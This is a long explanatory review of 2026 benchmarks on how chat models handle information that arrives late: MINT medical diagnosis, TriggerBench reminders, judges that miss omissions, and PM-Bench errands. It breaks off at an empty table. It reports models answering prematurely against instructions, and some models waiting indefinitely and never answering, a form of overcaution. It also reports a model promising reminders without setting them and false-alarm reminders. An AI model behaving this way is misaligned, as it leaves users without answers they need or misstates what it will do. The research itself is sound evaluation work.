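Models scored more than twice as high in conversations where they waited until the end to answer as in those where they answered almost immediately. Scores did not always rise with later attempts for individual models. DeepSeek-R1 had its highest score, 66.4 points, when its first attempt came 60–80% of the way through the conversation, and dropped to 50.2 when it waited longer. But all 15 models scored lower when their first attempt came at the earliest stage than when it came around the middle.

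This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign models to answer early or late. Some problems may both prompt early answers and be harder to get right. Laban and Hayashi favour the explanation that a premature answer contains guesses about missing details, which the model later treats as things the user said.

Another of their experiments supports this. After giving the information in pieces, the simulated user sent one more message restating every shard, and the model got a final try. GPT-4o then had everything in one place, as it did with the bullet points, but its own earlier replies were also in the transcript. Averaged over four tasks, it scored 90.9 with the bullet points alone, 59.1 when the information came in pieces, and 76.6 after the restatement, so repeating the information recovered only about half of the loss. Something earlier in the conversation must have still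 been lowering the score, most likely the model's own wrong answers. This suggests that when a user has two contracts to compare, an early verdict on the first could bias the comparison even after the second arrives.

All 15 models were available by April 2025, and several generations of stronger ones have followed, so the 39% should not be read as an estimate for the models people use at the end of 2026. The simulated conversations also differ from real ones in ways that could make the figure too high or too low. Real users rarely reveal exactly one fact per message. They also wander off, contradict themselves and sometimes never supply what is missing, which is why Laban and Hayashi think their figures probably understate the problem.

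### Medical cases with an instruction to wait

A doctor usually learns about a patient bit by bit and has to decide when there is enough information to make a diagnosis. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) presents MINT, a test of how language models handle this. It has 1,035 multiple-choice cases from five existing collections, the largest being MedQA with 600. A language model split each case into short statements and labelled them by type, such as symptoms, medical history or laboratory results. The average case takes just over nine turns. To check the effect of splitting the cases, the researchers gave models all the statements in one message, and accuracy was on average less than one percentage point lower than with the original text.

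The two conditions in the main comparison differ only in when the model sees the question. In the question-first condition, the model sees the question and the possible answers before it learns anything about the patient. Each later turn adds one statement, and the model must choose whether to wait, answer, or change an earlier answer. Its instructions are to wait if the information is insufficient. In the question-last condition, the same statements arrive in the same order, but the question appears only at the end.

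The test covered eleven models: three commercial, four open general-purpose and four that their developers had adapted for medicine. The table shows MedQA results for five of them, in percent.

| Model | Whole case at once | First answer, question first | Final answer, question first | Question last | Never answered, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
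| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 0.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 50.3 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5-mini diagnosed 95.5% of the cases correctly when it saw all the information, but only 76.5% of its first answers were right. Some drop is expected, since any doctor would also make more mistakes with partial information. The early answers count as a failure to wait because the model was allowed to hold off, knew it should do so when information was lacking, and answered anyway. Fang and colleagues report that more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns of conversations that ran 4 to 16 turns, though that figure seems to describe only GPT-5-mini, the model in the accompanying plot, rather than all eleven models.

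Some models did not wait for any information. Med42-70B chose a diagnosis in 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%. In cases with nine turns, Med42-70B first answered at turn 1.0 on average, GPT-5-mini at 3.7 and Claude at 6.5. The gap between the accuracy of a model's first answers and its accuracy on the whole case was smaller for the models that waited longer, at 50.0 points for Med42-70B, 15.7 for GPT-5-mini and 6.4 for Claude.

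Claude looks like the best at waiting on these numbers, but it often waited too long. In 21.7% of the MedQA cases, it still had not answered when the case was complete. Its 93.2% for final answers must exclude those cases, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. Counting every case, Claude diagnosed about 73% correctly, well below GPT-5-mini's 94%. MedGemma-27B never answered half of the cases, so it diagnosed only about 38% of the total correctly. Claude and MedGemma-27B almost always answered when the question came last, so they evidently had trouble recognising when they knew enough. A model that refuses to explain garden leave until it has both contracts makes the same mistake.

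### Recovering from an early answer

Most of the stronger models in MINT corrected themselves as they received more evidence. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0% of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. For the commercial models as a group, Fang and colleagues report 10.6 wrong-to-right changes for every right-to-wrong change. Small models were less reliable. Qwen2.5-3B changed a right answer to a wrong one in 16.0% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 9.6%.

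This seems to contradict Laban and Hayashi, who concluded that models which take a wrong turn do not recover. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In MINT, the model picks from a short list of diagnoses and is told at every turn that it can change its answer, so correcting an error only requires naming a different option. A model that has written forty lines of code on a false assumption has to find and remove everything that depended on it. Another possible explanation is that MINT's better models are newer. Answering early barely affected GPT-5-mini's final score, which was 94.8% with the question first and 95.0% with the question last. But Med42-70B, which always guessed at the start, scored nearly 11 points lower at the end when the question came first.

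Correcting a wrong answer helps only if the user is still there to read the correction. A patient who reads a wrong diagnosis at turn two may close the chat. For pending requests, the accuracy of the first answer is therefore arguably more important than that of the final answer, even though most benchmarks score the final answer.

### Laboratory results as a lure

Some kinds of information made models answer sooner than others did. To study this, Fang and colleagues took the 249 MedQA cases that include laboratory results and changed only when those results appeared. In ten-turn conversations, the results came at turn 2, 5 or 10.

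When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer in that turn in 75.0% of cases. The share fell to 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came at turn 10, largely because the model had usually answered already. For illnesses that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory work, such as hormonal disorders and infections, 88.0% of first answers came straight after early results, compared with 45.5% for other illnesses. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 36 cases, so they are imprecise, but the difference between 75% and 14% is too large to dismiss.

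Early laboratory results made GPT-5-mini answer sooner but did not clearly make it less accurate. Over all the reordered cases, its first answers were right 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones, presumably because laboratory findings are often informative enough to justify an answer. Fang and colleagues warn of an accuracy drop of up to 23.3% in connection with the placement of such evidence. That number matches the difference between Claude's first answers with the question first (69.1% correct) and with the question last (92.4%), when the results came late in both. The drop therefore appears to reflect the timing of the question more than that of the laboratory results.

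A contract can also contain a lure. If the first offer includes an unusually high salary, a model may recommend it before seeing the second contract, which could be even better. Nobody has tested this with job offers, and a high salary may not act as a lure the way a blood test does. But MINT gives a reason to check whether a model still waits when the first document looks decisive.

### How an open promise differs

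In the sharded conversations, the model gets no indication that more information is coming. Laban and Hayashi deliberately left this out, because an application can't predict how a user will spread out a request. A model that guesses when Jay will be ready has missed that the question lacks necessary facts, but it hasn't ignored a promise to send them, because Jay's story contains none. "I'll send the second contract tonight" is a much stronger cue, so the 39% drop could overstate how badly the same models would do when a user makes a promise like this.

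MINT, by contrast, gives the model more help with waiting than it would get in ordinary use. The instructions describe the task as having several turns and tell the model to wait when it lacks information, and the reply format always lists waiting as an option, none of which an ordinary user provides. GPT-5-mini still often answered too soon, which is more worrying than the same result would be without these aids. But MINT doesn't include a real promise of information either, since nobody tells the model which information is missing or when it will come. A model might well be more likely to wait for the blood tests if it were told they were due at turn 5.

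Both tests also give the model only one task. The whole conversation is about Jay's snowballs or the patient's illness, and each new message adds information about the same problem. The user with two job offers keeps asking about other things, so choosing "wait" would not be enough. In both tests the missing information always arrives, so neither tests whether a model would mention a contract that never came.

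## How tests plant a cue and check the reply

To test whether a model would speak up about a contract that never came, a researcher has to plant a cue early in a conversation, let the conversation move on, and then create a moment when the cue matters. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues used this design to build TriggerBench, which tests whether models remind users of things they mentioned in passing.

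### From a remark to a reminder

Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 scenarios by hand and had a language model produce many more in the same form. They threw out 35 faulty ones and kept 488. Each scenario specifies an early remark, a trigger, and the reminder that should follow. In one, a user says at 10:27 that they will share their screen during a client presentation. At 11:12 they say their part is over and they're going to open their bank's website to check on the rent. The model should remind them to stop sharing their screen first.

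The turns between the remark and the trigger never mention the risk, but they stay on the same general topic so that the remark doesn't stand out. Conversations average about 16 turns and 2,500 tokens. A longer version adds material from other sources to bring each conversation to roughly 40,000 tokens.

The scenarios fall into five groups, or "dimensions":

| Dimension | Scenarios | Early remark | Trigger |
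|---|---|---|---|
| State-tracking | 108 | The cello is in the trunk of the taxi | The user has arrived |
| Temporal grounding | 143 | Cell samples must go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes | 38 minutes later, the user leaves for lunch |
| Logical adherence | 133 | No takeaway order may cost more than $50 | The user wants an $85 sushi platter |
| Attention recovery | 56 | The user breaks off a performance review to help a cousin with maths | The cousin has understood and gone to bed |
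| Safe coding | 48 | A developer has switched off an administrator check while debugging | The developer wants to release the software |

In the missing contract example, the comparison is an unfinished task, like the performance review. The request for an acceptance email doesn't mention the missing contract, just as "I've arrived" doesn't mention the cello.

Every scenario has a clean version, in which the trigger stands alone, and a version with a competing request, which is a question Zhang and colleagues added after the trigger. For example, the user who is about to open the bank's website also asks how long rent payments usually take to clear. Everything before the added question is identical in both versions, so any drop in the score must come from that question.

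Three of the dimensions also have a negative control, in which nothing is pending any more. In the screen-sharing scenario, the presenter mentions before the trigger that the client has pointed out the shared screen and that they're stopping the share. In the takeaway scenario, the user orders a $25 sandwich meal instead of the sushi. The model should then say nothing about the screen or the spending limit. Zhang and colleagues left out negative controls for temporal grounding and attention recovery because they could not write natural ones. For example, a user who says "I'll wait until 14:15 before going to lunch" has already done the calculation the model was supposed to do.

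This gives 488 clean tasks, 488 with a competing request and 289 negative controls, or 1,265 in total. For each scenario outside safe coding, the researchers also append a matched recall question to the same conversation, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?"

### Checking that the cue does the work

A test like this can go wrong in two ways. The reminder may not follow even from a perfect memory of the conversation, so a model's failure to give it isn't evidence of a flaw in the model. The model may also be able to guess the reminder from the trigger alone, in which case a correct reply doesn't show that it remembered the conversation.

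Zhang and colleagues checked for both with GPT-4.1. They first gave it only the remark and the trigger, without the turns in between, and repaired or discarded scenarios in which it failed. They then gave it only the trigger, five times, and discarded scenarios in which it could still guess the right reminder. "We just pulled up to the airport" would be a bad trigger for a forgotten suitcase, because almost anyone would mention luggage.

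The results of these checks depend on which model runs them. A newer, more cautious model might respond to "I've arrived" with a general reminder to collect everything from the car, and the judge would probably accept that as a reminder about the cello. Repeating the trigger-only check on every model under test would show how much of each model's score comes from such guesses.

Models in TriggerBench also get more help than a typical user's chat model would. Their system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation) includes an instruction to watch for things the user said earlier. It lists objects left behind, approaching commitments, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks, which are the first four dimensions in the table, and states that a heads-up "is better than letting the user forget". The reminders are therefore unprompted only in that the user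 doesn't ask for them.

### Results with and without a competing request

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of three OpenAI models passed in the shorter conversations. "High" means GPT-5.2 reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Clean | With a competing request | Negative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

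Adding a simple question cut GPT-4.1's reminders in half and GPT-4o's by nearly two thirds. The acceptance email is a larger distraction than a question about rent because the model has to compose a whole text, so these two models would probably have written it without comment most of the time. GPT-5.2's reminder rate fell by less than seven percentage points. Reasoning explains much of why the drop was so small, since without it the model's rate fell from 89.8% on clean tasks to 64.6% on tasks with a competing request.

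GPT-5.2 did poorly on the negative controls (last column). In 162 of the 289, it raised a matter that the user had already dealt with or that no longer applied. For example, a user might see the assistant ask about the second contract after it has already compared the two. Reasoning made almost no difference, as the model passed 43.9% of the controls with it and 42.9% without it.

The system prompt may be partly to blame, since it tells models that reminding is better than letting the user forget. Zhang and colleagues reran 260 of the tasks with stricter instructions. When they warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty, it passed 55.0% of the negative controls instead of 41.7%, but its score with a competing request fell from 92% to 57%. When they told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant", its score rose from 19% to 65% with a competing request but fell from 88.3% to 53.3% on the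 negative controls. Both instructions mostly changed how readily the model gave reminders, without making it much better at telling when one was due.

### A model that always reminds

TriggerBench's headline score is the share of all 1,265 tasks that a model passes. Imagine a model that remembers every remark perfectly and always brings it up, whether or not it still matters. It would pass all 976 positive tasks (the clean ones and those with a competing request) and fail all 289 negative controls. Its score would be

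976 / 1,265 = 77.2%,

which is well above GPT-4.1's 60.0%. Of all the models and settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.2 with medium or high reasoning did better. Yet few people would want to use such a model, because it could never let a matter rest. A model that never reminded anyone of anything would score 289 / 1,265 = 22.8%.

The headline score rewards reminding because there are more than three positive tasks for every negative one. Averaging the pass rates on positive and negative tasks removes that advantage:

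| Model | Headline score | Average of positive and negative pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.9 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 83.2 | 69.4 |
| Always reminds | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| Never reminds | 22.8 | 50.0 |

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 shrinks from 31 points to 7, and the open-weight Qwen model matches GPT-5.2. The average is rough, because two dimensions have no negative controls and false alarms are not always as harmful as missed reminders. An unneeded reminder about a cello does little harm compared with losing the cello, although frequent false alarms can lead users to skip useful reminders too.

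It is better to judge a model by its three pass rates than by the total. GPT-5.2 almost always speaks up when it should, but it also speaks up in more than half of the cases when it shouldn't. A developer who sees only its total of 83.2% might conclude that it handles five situations out of six correctly.

### Adding a request for a heads-up

To measure how much an explicit request for a reminder would help, Zhang and colleagues added one to the early remark and changed nothing else. The user who put a camera case on a luggage rack now also asks for a heads-up if they seem to have forgotten it. The added sentence doesn't mention trains or getting off, because words shared with the trigger would make the connection easier to spot.

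The table gives GPT-4.1's scores, in percent, with and without the added request.

| Dimension | Clean | Clean, heads-up requested | Competing request | Competing request, heads-up requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-tracking | 57.4 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 60.2 |
| Temporal grounding | 58.7 | 81.1 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| Logical adherence | 96.2 | 99.2 | 64.7 | 87.2 |
| Attention recovery | 96.4 | 98.2 | 23.2 | 73.2 |

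With the user's request, GPT-4.1 went from missing over 40% of the clean state-tracking reminders to missing none. It could evidently keep track of a cello or a camera case, and had earlier mostly failed to treat the remark as something to act on. Its pass rate on the state-tracking negative controls fell from 82.4% to 73.2%, but the average of its positive and negative pass rates on state-tracking still rose from about 62% to about 77%. Telling GPT-4o to be hyper-vigilant raised its average only from 64% to 65%. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it makes sense that pointing to the one fact that matters works better than telling a model to watch for everything.

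"I'll send the second contract tonight" probably falls between the two wordings. It doesn't ask for a reminder, but unlike a remark about a luggage rack, it announces a future event that bears on something the user has asked for.

### Recalling the fact and acting on it

Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations from only the remark and the trigger to as many as 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the matched recall questions correctly at every length, but its rate of giving the reminder in clean tasks dropped from above 90% to below 40%. The rate for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, fell from 96% to 44%.

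The item checks account for part of the 90%, because they removed scenarios that GPT-4.1 couldn't solve from the remark and trigger alone. The drop is still real, because the scenarios are the same at every length. Late in a long conversation, a model may therefore still be able to report that the second contract is missing if asked, but not mention it otherwise.

The exception was logical adherence, where GPT-4o still gave about 90% of the reminders at 100,000 tokens. In this dimension, the trigger tends to repeat words from the remark. For example, a user who has set a limit on takeaway orders triggers the reminder by placing a takeaway order. The remark and trigger share no meaningful words in only 5% of pairs, compared with at least 94% in state-tracking, temporal grounding and attention recovery.

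*The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) reuses the TriggerBench conversations to measure this closeness differently. It converts each earlier user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks which message is most similar to the trigger. In the shorter conversations, the most similar message was the early remark in 71% of logical-adherence scenarios but only 13% of state-tracking ones. In 40,000-token conversations, the figures were 61% and 0%.

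Similarity matters a great deal in products that give the model only the earlier messages most like the newest one, rather than the whole conversation. With GPT-4.1, this kind of lookup lowered the headline score from 60.0% to 51.6%. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user mentions that they and their partner always drink an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 pm. At 4:35, after a long talk about organising camera files, the user asks what time it is. The lookup returned six messages about photography, and the model gave only the time. Letta-Sim, a system that writes important facts into a short note the model always sees, mentioned the toast and scored 62.3% overall.

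The email accepting an offer and the promised contract are about the same jobs, so they are probably easier to connect than a taxi's arrival and a cello. For that reason alone, a model could do better with the contract than we would expect from its state-tracking score.

A model also seems less likely to give a reminder if it does hard work between the remark and the trigger. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B-Thinking solve a problem from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, mid-conversation, and left its reasoning in the transcript. It gave the later reminder 76% of the time after about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but 40% of the time after about 50,000. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave 47.1% of the reminders if it had solved the problem and 37.8% if it had not. The researchers take this to mean that struggling with a problem uses up spare capacity. They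 may be right, but the wrong answers come mostly from a few hard problems, and something else about those problems could be responsible.

### Marking what a reply leaves out

GPT-4o judged whether each TriggerBench reply conveyed the expected reminder, based on the remark, the trigger, the reply and a description of that reminder. For some negative controls it received only the reply and the description, because the original remark would have contradicted the altered conversation. Two of the researchers marked a sample of 104 replies by hand. Their marks matched each other on 97.1% of the replies, and GPT-4o's matched theirs on 94.2% and 93.3%. Errors of that size can't explain the large gaps between models. But the sample contained only 24 negative controls, and the two researchers disagreed most on those.

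This judge had an easier job than one that has to work out for itself what a reply should have mentioned. Fox, Markham and colleagues studied the harder job in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), using clinical notes of the kind that AI scribes write from consultations. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one flaw. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered.

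Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when content had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt, taking votes among several runs, and automatically optimising the prompt for the same open question did not make detection of omissions usable. Fox and colleagues suspect that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at.

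It helped to have the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound ones, and another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, and both failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

Clinical notes differ from chat replies, but an acceptance email that doesn't mention the second contract has the same kind of flaw. A judge asked to rate the email's helpfulness could easily give it full marks for tone and completeness. The same judge only has to look for one statement if the question is whether the reply tells the user that the second contract hasn't arrived. TriggerBench uses closed questions like this. Fox and colleagues' finding that judges miss omissions is therefore mainly a concern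 for researchers who don't write down the expected reminder in advance, and for companies that use open-ended judges to look for missed follow-ups in real chats.

A closed question can still be too narrow. The TriggerBench judge checks only for the reminder, not whether the model also answered the competing request or gave the reminder early enough in the reply to be useful. A model that ignored the question about rent and talked only about the shared screen would pass.

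### What counts as a request

Finding pending requests in existing conversations requires a rule for recognising them, and the obvious rules miss indirect requests. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in MemPABench, an October test of whether personal assistants learn how much a user likes to be asked, told and reminded. A language model plays the user, and an automatic checker reads its messages to keep it on script. Under the checker's "carries_an_ask" rule, a message contains a request if the user asks a question, gives an instruction, or says that they want or need something from the assistant. Reporting a fact doesn't count, and neither does stalling with "hold on". A command to leave something as it is doesn't count either, because it gives the assistant nothing to do at that moment.

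This rule works for checking whether the simulated user has given the assistant something to do now, but it would be a poor way to search for pending requests. "I'll send the second contract tonight" only reports a plan, so the rule would label it as no request. If the user added "What does garden leave mean?", the message would count as a request, but only because of that question, and the label would not reveal the pending request to compare the contracts. A scorer that counts only questions and instructions would also give no credit to a model that stalls with "Hold on until you've sent the other contract", though that may be the right reply to a user who wants a verdict.

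Another rule from Li and colleagues would be more useful here. It checks whether the user has provided a piece of information, and "I will give you the wording later" does not count. A test of promised information must also distinguish between announcing a document and sending it.

Questions from the model can also be hard to score. Tang and colleagues looked for cases where a model had a scheduler and promised a reminder but never set it. By their detector's count, 16.4% of the promises that needed the scheduler came without a call to it. In more than half of these, the model was waiting for a detail it needed, with replies such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" Without those replies, the figure was 7.6%. A test of the acceptance email would face the same problem if the model asked "Do you still want me to write it?", because that question is neither a missed reminder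 nor a finished reply.

### Written conversations and older models

The TriggerBench scenarios are invented, and a language model wrote most of them. Invented conversations contain no private information, and a researcher can change one sentence and leave the rest alone, which is impossible with a real chat. But their cues may be too tidy. A real user might mention the second contract in half a sentence, misspell the company's name, and send the document a week later in another conversation.

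Some researchers base simulated users on real people to make them more lifelike. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built theirs from months of chatbot conversations donated by 22 people. They inserted a mental health crisis halfway through 60 simulated sessions and studied the support that an assistant with a memory, running on Gemma 4 31B, gave afterwards. It often recommended next steps before the user was ready and often left out the follow-up that clinicians expected. These errors resemble those in the job-offer example, where the model gives its verdict too early and never mentions the missing contract.

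To check the simulation, three reviewers read a mixture of real and simulated messages without knowing which were real. They judged 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones to be faithful to the description of the user. This is encouraging, but the reviewers judged only single messages. Each message can fit the description while the whole conversation is more orderly than one a person would produce. The check also covered only five of the users.

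The age of the models is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to know what chat models do now. GPT-5.2 was the newest model in TriggerBench, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 series. The weakness with competing requests nearly disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which shows how fast such results go out of date. False alarms got worse over the same span, so only a new run could show whether newer models have improved in every respect.

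### The nearest tests to a promised document

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which a user promises to send something later, turns to other matters, and then either sends it or doesn't. *AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) is one of several tests that come close. In it, a user uploads pictures of similar dresses in batches, and the model asks yes-or-no questions to work out which one the user has in mind. The model must not ask any until the user writes "End of uploading". Earlier questions count as premature, and the open-source models in the study sometimes asked them. But the rule is explicit and nothing else happens during the upload, so a model doesn't have to infer that it should wait, or remember to wait while doing something else.

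*When Intent Arrives Late* (2026) does something similar with speech models. The speaker pauses before the part of the request that reveals what they want, and the test measures how often the model starts talking during the pause. Two of the four models, PersonaPlex and Moshi, started talking more often when the pause lasted half a second, while VoiceChat-11B never did until the pause reached a full second. The pause falls within a single request, so the model doesn't need to remember anything for later.

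In two tasks from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer asks an agent to confirm that a note or file has arrived when none has, and the agent should say that it is missing. The customer asks about the file directly, as in a recall question. *ProactBench* (2026) covers needs that users only imply, but it explicitly excludes requests for clarification, so a model would get no credit for asking where the contract is.

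### A test for the promised contract

A test of the job-offer case can combine the methods of these studies. Every conversation would start with the user asking for help choosing between two jobs, pasting in a contract from a company called Harwick, saying the other contract will follow tonight, and asking what garden leave means. Ten or so turns about pensions and commuting come next. After that, the conversations differ only in what has happened to the promise to send the second contract and in the user's last message.

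| Condition | What has happened | Last message | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The second contract arrives now | "Here it is." | Compares the two contracts |
| Open, no task | It never arrived | "I'm going to accept Harwick's offer." | Says that it is missing |
| Open, competing request | It never arrived | "Write an email accepting Harwick's offer." | Says that it is missing and writes the email |
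| Kept | It arrived and the model compared both | Same request | Writes the email only |
| Withdrawn | The user turned the other company down by phone | Same request | Writes the email only |
| No promise | The user only ever mentioned Harwick | Same request | Writes the email only |
| Recall | It never arrived | "Have I sent you both contracts?" | Says no |

In the "no promise" condition, the opening also has to change, so that the user asks whether to take the Harwick job and mentions no other. This condition measures how often a model suggests looking at other offers by default. The last message names the company because "the first offer" would reveal that there is a second. Dates and times on the messages also matter, because a model without a clock can't tell whether the evening has come. If the user asks for the email the next morning, "tonight" has passed and the contract is overdue.

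Another version of the opening would add "Please tell me if I forget", to measure how much less effective the promise alone is than an explicit request. Yet another would replace the question about garden leave with "Which job should I take?", which a model can't answer firmly without the second contract.

The judge would see one reply at a time and answer closed questions about it, without knowing which condition the conversation belongs to.

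| Reply | Question | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| To the first message | Does it explain garden leave? | Yes |
| To the first message | Does it recommend accepting or rejecting a job? | No |
| To the first message | Does it promise to act when the model won't be running? | No |
| To the delivery | Does it compare the two contracts? | Yes |
| To the email request | Does it contain a complete draft? | Yes |
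| To the email request | Does it say that the second contract is missing? | Yes if the promise is open, otherwise no |
| To the email request, promise open | Does this come before the draft and outside it? | Yes |

A reply that asks "Do you still want me to write it?" would get its own label, since it warns the user but doesn't do the work. The test should record whether the first reply mentions the later comparison, but this shouldn't affect the score, because not mentioning it at that point is acceptable. People should also mark a few hundred replies, including many negative controls.

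A scenario should count as passed only if the model responds correctly to the open, kept and withdrawn versions of the email request. That way, a model that always mentions the contract would score zero, as would one that never does. Li and colleagues score some of their tasks similarly, giving credit only when an assistant chooses correctly in both of two matched situations. If the TriggerBench scenarios with negative controls were scored this way, GPT-5.2 would get at most 43.9%, even if all its reminders were correct.

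The test should include some conversations in which the model writes its own replies and others in which it receives a fixed transcript. A fixed transcript gives every model the same conversation, but Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave more reminders later if it had written its own response to the early remark. A model that has told the user "I'll compare the two when you send the second contract" may have a similar advantage, and testing both set-ups would show how large it is.

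The test should cover more than job offers, since a model might have learned something particular about contracts. The same structure works for a second medical report, a rival quote from a builder, or the missing half of a data set. With 200 scenarios, a pass rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Each scenario should run several times, since results vary between runs. Volunteers could write the promises in their own words, which would add vaguer cues such as "the other one's coming, my brother has it".

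## Carrying out deferred tasks and returning after an interruption

If a model writes the acceptance email without comment, it may have forgotten the comparison, or it may never have realised the user wanted one. Several tests from 2026 avoid this ambiguity by telling the model explicitly what to do and when. They use formatting instructions, errands in a simulated week, and spoken reports that a user interrupts.

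### Instructions due at the end of a reply

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, March 2026) tested whether models still obey a formatting instruction when they also have to solve another task. The instructions came from IFEval, a collection of prompts whose requirements a short program can check, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. Each of the 90 prompts already asked for a piece of writing. Mittal then added a second task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five school maths problems, or a news article to summarise. The study covered more than 8,000 prompts on o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

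Without the added task, the models followed 86% to 89% of the instructions. Compliance fell with every kind of added task. The drops are given as 2% to 21% in Mittal's abstract, but the detailed results range from 1.1 percentage points for Llama with a trivia question to 19.5 for o4-mini with five maths problems. More work did not always mean a bigger drop, as DeepSeek complied more often with three maths problems than with one.

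Compliance fell most for instructions due at the end of the reply. When Mittal added one maths problem, compliance with "end with this phrase" fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a ban at every word, whereas an ending comes due only after hundreds of words about something else. A deferred request also comes due after other work. If that work makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in the same message, it could also make the model less likely to keep a promise made twenty messages earlier.

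The pattern is only suggestive, because each type of instruction had only six prompts and some types don't fit. Compliance with the instruction to write in capitals fell by 17 to 22 points, even though that instruction also applies to every word. A postscript comes at the end, but in a separate experiment that combined several instructions, DeepSeek always wrote it and Llama did so 98.6% of the time.

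Some of the failures come from applying an instruction to only part of the reply, rather than from forgetting it. Mittal read 187 replies in which a model solved an added task but broke an instruction it had obeyed without that task. In 44 of them, the model produced the required ending and then kept writing. For example, one prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finishes with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The o4-mini model ended the song with "Peace!" and put the summary underneath. It applied the instruction to the song, as many people would. It could have complied only by writing the summary first.

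Mittal also tried announcing the instruction at the top of the prompt and adding a reminder at the bottom, which brought compliance to at least 90% in every condition. But this version also dropped the original piece of writing, so the models had less to do. In the experiment with several instructions, adding the final reminder raised average compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points.

Mittal's test only approximates remembering across turns, because the instruction and the other task arrive in one message, the model answers both in one reply, and it never has to recall the instruction in response to a later event. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) had already included a test that spans several turns, in which the user supplies a quotation and asks the model to append it to a particular later reply, while the conversation moves on to other tasks. This was one of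 eleven tests. Over the full set, GPT-4o scored 7.6 out of 11 when the researchers ran each test separately and 5.6 when they mixed the tests together and spread each over 32,000 tokens. Most of the tests concern recall, however, so the drop is little evidence about deferred tasks in particular.

### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), released in July, spreads deferred tasks over seven simulated days. Liu and Gabriel adapted it from Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how people remember errands. An AI agent goes through the week in 80 steps. At each step, it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to carry on. It also sees a menu of actions and must select any that are due now. The menu also includes tasks that are due later and decoys.

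| Kind of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Due at an event | 57 | Take an antibiotic at breakfast |
| Due at a time | 26 | Send an email to the library at 11:50 |
| Due after an event the agent must look up | 15 | Finish a form once the appointment portal posts it |
| Announced on an earlier day | 7 | Bring the pickup code when the light on the package locker is on |

A task can belong to more than one row. The scenes don't show the time, the agent's email or nine other sources of information, so the agent has to check them. Eleven updates during the week cancel, replace or reschedule tasks, so remembering the original instruction is sometimes not enough.

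Liu and Gabriel score the agent with

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP (true positives) counts the due actions that the agent selected, FP (false positives) the actions it selected that were not due, and FN (false negatives) the due actions it left out. Suppose an agent is due to send a budget note, respond to a moved call and check in with a manager. If it sends the note and also does something irrelevant, it has one true positive, one false positive and two false negatives, so its score is 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 40%. Doing the first two tasks and nothing else would score 4 / 5 = 80%, and doing all three along with five irrelevant actions would score 6 / 11, or about 55%. The real score adds up the counts for the whole week before dividing. An agent that does a task too early and then considers it finished is penalized twice, because the early action is a false positive and the later omission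 is a false negative.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight configurations. The simplest was a single agent with no aids. Others gave the agent a to-do list of up to five items, or periodic reminders to look up hidden information, which were either automatic or switched on by the agent. In another, three helper agents advised a coordinator. The last two reused the information the helpers had gathered but let the helpers vote on what to do.

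| Configuration | Average Set-F1 (%) | False positives, all models | Tasks from an earlier day completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
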